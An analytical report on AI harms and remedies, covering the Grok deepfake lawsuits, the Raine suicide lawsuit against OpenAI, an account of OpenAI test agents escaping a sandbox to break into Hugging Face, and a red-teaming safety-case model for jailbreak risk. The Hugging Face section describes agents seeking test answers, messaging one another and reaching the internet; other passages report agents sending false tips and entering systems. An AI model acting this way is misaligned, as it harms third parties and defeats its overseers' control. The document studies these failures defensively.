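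The victims' experiences also show why a faster correction wouldn't have been enough. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the case of a South Carolina woman who posted a photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. According to her lawsuit, X refused to remove the image, and more than a hundred people saw it in the three days it stayed up. She feared that her employer or colleagues might be among them. Faster removal would have reduced the number of people who saw the image, but it couldn't have reversed the exposure that had already happened.

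Three teenagers from Tennessee have even less chance of a full remedy. They allege that somebody used a third-party app that ran on Grok to turn their yearbook and social media photographs into sexual images. SFist's *Teens Sue xAI, Allege Grok Was Used to Create Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026) reports that people traded the images on Discord and Telegram. xAI could cut off the app, but it has no control over copies on those services or on the traders' devices. Police arrested the person accused of making the images, which may prevent more of them but doesn't remove the existing ones.

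Victims are more likely to get money than any other remedy, but even that is far from certain. A victim who wins a large sum still wouldn't know who has copies of the images. By late November, individuals had filed more than a dozen lawsuits over Grok's images. In a British case, the company argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated content can't breach a person's right to privacy. The US Senate has passed a bill, the DEFIANCE Act, that would give victims of such images a federal right to sue.

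A rule against undressing photographs of real people would have prevented most of this harm. It would inconvenience some honest users, such as a shop that wants to show its own models in swimwear, but that inconvenience is small compared with what happened to the women and children in the images.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for his schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) asks for a jury trial on claims that include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

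His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring worked but led to no action. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence (Orlins, *Objection*). The lawsuit claims that OpenAI let the conversations continue because it put engagement ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). His parents contrast this with requests for copyrighted material, which OpenAI did block (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

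OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its response, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm, and that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Thubron notes in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the chat logs in OpenAI's filing are sealed, so outsiders can't check which side describes them more fairly.

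Both sides could be right about the numbers, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still say something dangerous on another occasion. OpenAI's argument about earlier risk factors is relevant to what caused the boy's death, but it is a weak defence of the monitoring, because such a system should help people who have had suicidal thoughts for years, as he had.

If the complaint's figures are correct, false alarms are also a poor excuse for inaction. One flagged message might be a line from a school essay, but 377 from one account should have prompted a person to review the account. Deciding what that person should do next is harder. Ending the conversation might leave a teenager alone with the same thoughts, and telling a parent could be dangerous if the parent is abusive. A developer needs to decide this with doctors and crisis workers before release, because the reviewer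 may have only minutes to act.

After the lawsuit, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and alert them if it determines that a teenager may be in distress, as Metz reported for Bloomberg. These controls could save other children. The courts may award Adam's parents damages, but no remedy can repair the harm to him.

The case was still unresolved in October 2026. In February, a San Francisco judge had agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and put them on hold until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). Lawyers filed four more private suits on 14 October and expected them to join that proceeding.

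In one of the related suits, Tech Justice Law Project, which has brought many of these cases with other lawyers, objects that OpenAI chose to release powerful products first and learn from the consequences. That criticism goes too far when applied to a chatbot that misquotes a returns policy. It is much stronger for conversations about suicide, because OpenAI could have known before release that some users would be in danger and that a bad answer might contribute to a death.

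### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and it ran them in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models looked for the answers to the test instead of solving it as intended. They inferred that Hugging Face might have them, and broke into it.

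The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in the test. Staff advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff discover that agents have taken control of a service that supplies them with software. They take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
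| 8 July | Agents find a different weakness and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack has affected its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
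| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The main model behind the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so if monitoring had depended on a public release, it would never have started. Monitoring for this kind of harm has to begin as soon as an agent can act, which may be during training.

OpenAI was already monitoring its research systems, but the first two alerts didn't prevent the attack. After the second, staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand that the agents were leaving messages for one another and sharing what they learned. OpenAI has acknowledged in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also commissioned an outside review from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine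 only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both early alerts fell outside that period.

The alert on 19 July didn't mention Hugging Face. Investigators made the connection the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had therefore spent several days responding to the attack without knowing who was behind it, while the company that could identify the attacker was asking about its own data.

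Some of the damage was easy to repair. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and OpenAI began rebuilding its compromised systems. But the agents had also downloaded four private collections of code and seen limited internal data, which replacing credentials doesn't undo. It also took time to discover what the agents had reached. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face first reported access to limited internal datasets and credentials, and added findings about customers' content 11 days later.

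OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have helped. When it replayed some of the agents' work, its automatic reviewer flagged many dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran this test itself, after its staff knew what to look for. The result also raises the question of why no similar reviewer monitored the original test. OpenAI could have measured the model's abilities almost as well with a reviewer that stepped in only when an agent left the sandbox.

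Other unauthorised actions have done much less harm. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes how one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government Medicare portal that contained only aggregate health statistics. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

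Detection was slow even in some serious cases. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests in May, and Google disclosed this in September after a newspaper asked. Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its models only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Correction might be enough for the false police tip, but a developer can't know in advance that its agent will do nothing worse. It makes more sense to restrict what the agent can reach.

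### What the methods add when the harm is permanent

Developers have to build barriers against permanent harms before release. Monitoring and bug bounties can then test those barriers and help maintain them, because attackers keep looking for new ways through. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar distinction in the last chapter of their paper. In their model, removing a dangerous ability from an agent protects against attackers no matter how skilled they become, while detection has to keep improving to match them.

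If legitimate users need the same ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards such as classifiers and account bans instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the simpler one, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help an attacker. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to show that its safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

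*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out an imaginary developer's argument that its AI assistant adds no more than an agreed amount of risk. The paper concentrates on novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

The evidence comes from red-teamers who try to get past the safeguards. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to know. The red-teamers then try to get answers to these requests. The developer records how long each answer takes and adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, such as the days needed to open a new account under a false identity.

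The developer can then estimate the risk with this formula:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this formula, a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from each success. The function p(t) is the chance of success after working for a time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, so the integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates R with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce this risk by forcing attackers to spend time evading them, which leaves less time for the attack.

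In this invented example, 20 novices a year attempt an attack. Ten give up after three months and ten after a year. The safeguards take up three-quarters of their time, so a year's work achieves only as much as three months with an assistant without safeguards. The developer has decided to allow at most 0.1 additional successful attacks a year because of the assistant.

| Situation | Chance of success in 3 months | Chance of success in a year | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
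|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Safeguards work as tested | 0% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A new jailbreak spreads | 0.5% | 3% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| No safeguards | 1% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The developer releases the assistant because 0.05 is below the limit. Later, a bounty hunter finds a jailbreak that reduces the share of time lost to safeguards from three-quarters to one-quarter. With the new figure, the formula gives an added risk of 0.30, three times the limit. The developer now has to repair the safeguards or restrict access. If it had stopped testing at release, it would still believe the risk was 0.05.

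Clymer and colleagues recommend continuing this testing for as long as the assistant is in use. The red team could include bounty hunters, and it should search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would. The imaginary developer buys black-market jailbreaks once a novice could afford them, and it retrains its models every day on the attacks it discovers.

The developer also promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month of identifying it. Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In the simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit because novices needed time to turn the answers into an attack, so a fix within one month was fast enough.

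The weakest assumption is that attackers will be this slow. The month begins only when the developer identifies the danger, so in the simulation the developer would have about two months to discover the jailbreak. A careful attacker might keep the jailbreak secret for longer. Another assumption is that novices ask a steady number of questions each day and gain little from asking more. But somebody with a universal jailbreak could ask every question in a weekend and save the answers, which they would still have when the developer restricted the assistant a month later.

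Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, many of which come from expert judgement. The one-month period is arbitrary, and they leave faster threats as an open question. The estimate is still useful for deciding when to act, because a sudden fall in the time it takes to get past the safeguards is a warning even if nobody knows the exact risk. But a month would have been far too long at Hugging Face, where the agents reached the internet and broke in three days later.
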